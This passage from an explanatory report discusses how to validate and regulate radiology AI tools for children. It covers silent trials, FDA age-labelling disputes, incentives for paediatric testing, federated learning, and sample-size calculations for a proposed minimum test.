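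Shelmerdine and colleagues recommend that hospitals define the clinical problem, choose a tool validated on children, pilot it locally, and expand its use gradually. The pilot can use stored images or be a silent trial, in which the software analyses new scans but clinicians don't see its output. A silent trial protects patients from the tool's errors and can include the blurred and rotated images that the Freiburg researchers removed from their study. But it can't show how clinicians would respond to the output.

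Once a tool is in use, hospitals should regularly compare its output with radiologists' readings or patients' outcomes. In some audits, reviewers should not know whether a report came from a person or from AI. Staff should record harmful events in the hospital's incident system. The societies also call for clear protocols for handling discrepancies, but they don't provide one. A usable protocol would have to specify who decides when a junior doctor's reading differs from the tool's output at night, and who checks the decision later. The next-day review in Leipzig is one working example.

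All staff would learn how to check which patients a tool is intended for, and why adult tools may fail on children. Those in children's imaging would also learn about automation bias, alarm fatigue and loss of skill. Such training may help staff choose suitable tools, but warnings did not prevent overreliance in the experiments described earlier.

For now, the societies rule out using AI in child abuse investigations and other legal cases. They consider it unready for these cases, which need human judgement and assessment by several specialties.

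### Who decides what is accurate enough

The six-society statement sets no numerical thresholds. Shelmerdine and colleagues argue that acceptable accuracy depends on the setting, the patients and the current standard of care, so a committee of clinicians and managers at each hospital should define it. This makes sense because a false-alarm rate that is only annoying when a paediatric radiologist checks every mark could be dangerous when a junior doctor acts alone. A hospital without a paediatric radiologist might also benefit from a tool that a children's hospital would reject.

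However, few hospitals could run the tests this decision requires. In a letter to the FDA, the ACR (2021) supported testing at each site but conceded that most facilities lack the resources to evaluate every model they are considering. In a later letter, the ACR (2026) added that US radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI, and that most practices, especially small ones, will have to rely on manufacturers' assurances.

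The second letter responded to a petition to exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review. The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. The decision keeps the FDA's review in place, but hospitals still have no money for local testing.

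One solution would be a national standard that specifies which children to test the AI on, how to establish their diagnoses and how precise the results must be. Each hospital would then decide whether the published results were good enough for its own patients and staff. The societies don't propose this, but it is compatible with their objection to universal thresholds.

### The dispute over age labels

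The ACR's working group on AI for children published a white paper, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Sammer, Akbari and colleagues, 2023), which describes the lack of AI for children as a problem of health equity. According to a summary by the ACR (2023), the group wants hospitals to test adult algorithms on children before using them, and regulators to be more open about whether datasets include children.

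According to ACR's *Pediatric Radiology AI Resources*, the working group's campaign, Image IntelliGently, asks for every FDA label to state the ages of the people on whom the company tested the device and the ages for which it is suitable. The campaign also asks for a warning on the label if the FDA has not cleared the device for children.

The case for compulsory labels is that clinicians can't judge whether a result applies to a two-year-old without knowing which patients the AI was tested on. This information matters well beyond children's hospitals, since an ACR memo on triage software estimates that 75% of children's imaging has historically taken place in health systems that also treat adults. In its 2021 letter, the ACR asked for a short public summary, similar to a food label, with a prominent section that describes the evidence for use in children or states that there is none.

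Standard wording for age ranges would also help. In *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices*, Zapotoczny, Snitman and colleagues (2025) examined 101 high-risk devices from the FDA's reports to Congress on paediatric devices. Only 8 used the FDA's recommended age groups, and 51 were for patients aged 18 or over. In their audit of AI devices, Zapotoczny and colleagues propose that the FDA record ages in structured data fields. Companies that market a tool for "all ages" would have to report its performance in children or justify leaving it out.

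Three commentators, two of them from Baylor College of Medicine in Texas, agree that companies should disclose whether a device is for children and whether its validation included them. But in Policywise, they warn that with disclosure alone, "passive omission of children could become active exclusion". Developing a device for children is expensive because the market is small, children's bodies change as they grow, and ethical rules limit trials. If a company must say whether its device is for children but testing costs as much as before, its cheapest option is to label the device "not indicated for pediatric use".

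The commentators' consortium has supported more than 250 developers of children's devices, so they know these costs well, but they also have an interest in more support for them. Their warning is a prediction, and they cite no case in which a labelling rule had this effect.

A label that excludes children is not obviously worse than one that doesn't mention them, since it at least warns doctors, who can still legally use the tool. But hospitals might stop using tools that work reasonably well on older children, and companies might lose any remaining reason to test their tools on children.

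The ACR's proposed rule would require companies to disclose both the ages a tool is intended for and the ages it was tested on. A doctor could then learn, for example, that a tool sold for adults had been tried on teenagers. If the rule covered only intended ages, a company could exclude children and say nothing more. Even under the ACR's version, a company could avoid disclosing poor results in children by never testing the tool on them, so many supporters of labels also want incentives for pediatric testing.

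### Incentives and shared data

Commentary in Policywise calls for simpler validation, smaller samples and wider acceptance of real-world evidence, meaning data from routine care. It also suggests incentives like those for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, and humanitarian use devices, the medical device equivalent. The humanitarian device model needs care because the FDA can authorise these devices without the usual proof of effectiveness, and a validation standard needs to establish whether adult-trained tools are effective in children.

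US drug law offers another model. Health Imaging's *Radiologists want ‘immediate’ action to ensure AI is safe, effective* describes an earlier article in which Sammer and co-authors cite 2002 and 2003 laws that let the FDA reward companies for developing children's drugs and require them to do so. The group wants Congress to pass similar laws for imaging AI. If companies had to test their tools on children, they could not avoid the cost by excluding children on the label, though some might not sell the tools at all.

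Public money could pay for some of the work. The ACR (2022) asked the US National Institutes of Health to use a planned partnership with industry to make children's data available and to help validate or retrain software designed for adult patients. Zapotoczny and colleagues suggest setting up device trial units at children's hospitals or a nationwide trial network. A permanent network could save each company from having to recruit hospitals one by one. It should also include general hospitals, because many children are scanned there.

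Zapotoczny and colleagues also propose change control plans for children, under which the FDA would agree in advance to certain updates if the company collected more evidence after the tool went on sale. The company could then extend the label to younger patients as results came in. Silent trials would be a safer way to collect that evidence than letting doctors act on a tool untested at those ages.

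Few hospitals could supply enough images on their own. One research programme, NeoCLIP, assembled just over 20,000 chest X-rays of newborns, spanning 16 years. The societies therefore want national and international registries for rare diseases. A 2026 review by Gupta and colleagues recommends federated learning, according to AuntMinnieEurope. In this method, each hospital keeps its images on site, trains a copy of a model on them and shares only the updated settings. A coordinator then combines the settings from all the hospitals into one model.

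Testing could work similarly. Each hospital would run the same finished tool and report only how many results were correct and incorrect in each age group. Nobody outside a hospital could check its diagnoses, so the participants would need common rules and perhaps a small shared sample for experts to reread.

### A minimum test

None of these documents describes a complete test. The test below is based on their recommendations and on the weaknesses of earlier studies. The last column shows which parts are published recommendations and which are inferences.

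| Part of the test | Minimum requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Age bands | First 28 days; 29 days to under 2 years; 2–6; 7–11; 12–17 | FDA age groups, except that the split at 7 and the limit of 17 are inferences |
| Patients | Every eligible child scanned in a set period at several hospitals that supplied no training images | Gupta and colleagues recommend external validation; taking consecutive cases is an inference |
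| Reference standard | Two paediatric radiologists who can't see the tool's output, plus CT or follow-up where available | Inference from the Korean and Freiburg chest studies |
| Operating threshold | Chosen on other children and fixed before the test | Inference from the same studies |
| Results | Sensitivity, specificity and number of children for each finding in each band | Shelmerdine and colleagues ask for results by age group; the rest is an inference |
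| Readers | The same clinicians read with and without the tool, including images it got wrong | Inference from the experiments on wrong advice |

The split at 7 follows the Freiburg study, where the tool raised far more false alarms at ages 2 to 6 than at 7 to 14. The upper limit of 17 keeps the oldest band from being filled with young adults, which the FDA's definition would allow.

The reader test can use the tool's mistakes. A tool with 90% sensitivity will miss about 14 of every 139 children with disease, the same number of misses as in the Nottingham experiment. Each clinician would read the images twice, at least four weeks apart, with half starting with the tool and half without it. The clinicians should include general radiologists and emergency doctors as well as paediatric radiologists. The researchers would report accuracy separately for images the tool got wrong, then weight the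 results by how often such errors occur in practice.

The ACR is less convinced that manufacturers need reader studies. In comments on the FDA's draft guidance, the ACR (2025) suggested that monitoring after sale could replace studies of whether a tool improves readers' performance. In its 2026 letter, the ACR argued that such studies may matter less if only people qualified to interpret images unaided use the tool. Dropping the studies would make authorisation cheaper. However, the Nottingham readers were fully qualified, and the tool's misses still misled them.

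Monitoring might not reveal this problem. In 2021, the ACR proposed a registry that would check whether radiologists' reports agreed with the AI. If a tool missed 100 fractures and radiologists working independently found 71 of them, the registry would record 71 disagreements. If the radiologists came to rely on the tool and found only 39, it would record 39. The registry would show better agreement even though 32 more fractures had gone undiagnosed. Detecting the change would require data on later outcomes or a second reading by someone who had not seen the AI's result.

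### How many children it would take

The number of diseased children needed in each band depends on the expected sensitivity, *S*, and the acceptable margin of error, *d*. For 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

number of diseased children = 1.96² × *S* × (1 − *S*) / *d*².

With *S* at 0.90 and *d* at 0.05, the required number of pneumothorax cases per band is 138.3, which rounds up to the 139 mentioned earlier. In Freiburg, 2 of 958 children had a pneumothorax. At that rate, a consecutive series would need 139 × 958 / 2, or roughly 67,000 X-rays per band, and about 333,000 for five bands.

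The next table applies the same calculation to other findings in the Freiburg study and to a margin of 10 points, which requires only 35 diseased children.

| Finding | Cases among 958 children | X-rays per band, margin of 5 points | X-rays per band, margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 144 | About 930 | About 230 |
| Partial lung collapse | 24 | About 5,500 | About 1,400 |
| Mediastinum widened by a mass | 6 | About 22,000 | About 5,600 |
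| Pneumothorax | 2 | About 67,000 | About 17,000 |

A consecutive test is therefore realistic for consolidation, a common sign of pneumonia, but not for pneumothorax at a single hospital. A hospital that took 5,000 chest X-rays a year in one age band would need 13 years to complete the pneumothorax test, and the company would probably have replaced the software by then.

The figure of 67,000 is very uncertain because it is based on two cases. The true rate could plausibly be from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 130, which would require from 550,000 down to 18,000 X-rays. The rate may also differ by age, and the Freiburg study included nobody under 2. The larger Korean study had only about 8 pneumothoraces in children aged 2 or younger, so reaching 139 cases in that group would have taken about 17 sets of the same size.

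Specificity is much easier to measure, because most children in a consecutive series don't have the disease. About 3,500 children without the disease would be enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within one percentage point.

Smaller samples could still expose a serious failure, as a commentary in Policywise suggests. If a tool detected only half of pneumothoraces in infants, a test on 35 cases would typically put its sensitivity between about 33% and 67%, which rules out 90%. The same test couldn't reliably distinguish a tool with 90% sensitivity from one with 82%. A small study is therefore a reasonable first check, but a good result from one is weak evidence that a tool is safe.

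### Enriched and pooled samples

Researchers can avoid scanning 67,000 children by using an enriched sample, which combines known cases found in hospital records with a group of healthy children. They would then have to recalculate the positive predictive value using the local disease rate.

The loss of subtle cases is harder to correct. A search of old reports for "pneumothorax" finds only the cases a radiologist noticed, and researchers may then prefer the clearest examples. Suppose a tool detects 95% of obvious cases and 60% of subtle ones. If 30% of cases in practice are subtle, its sensitivity is 84.5%. In an enriched sample where only 10% are subtle, its sensitivity would appear to be 91.5%. Researchers could reduce this error by including every confirmed case from a set period and using later scans and diagnoses to look for missed ones.

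Enrichment can also change how clinicians read images. Researchers could mix the cases the tool got wrong into a longer series of mostly healthy children, but each reader would need much more time.

If hospitals pooled their cases, twenty of them could each contribute about 3,350 X-rays per age band instead of one contributing 67,000. But the combined result could hide poor performance at a hospital caused by its scanners or patients, and most hospitals would have too few cases to check their own results. At the Freiburg rate, each would contribute only about seven pneumothoraces per age band. Differences in how hospitals define a finding would also make the combined result harder to interpret.

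Pooling results across ages would defeat the purpose of the test, since the overall figure in the larger Korean study hid the missed pneumothoraces in the youngest children. Pooling results across different findings can also hide failures, as it did with partial lung collapse in Freiburg.

A practical test could combine two kinds of sample. A consecutive series in each age band would measure specificity and the detection of common diseases. To measure the detection of rare diseases, a network of hospitals would contribute every confirmed case over several years. The age bands would stay separate even if the youngest reached only 35 cases, but the results would then have to state the wider margin of error for that band.
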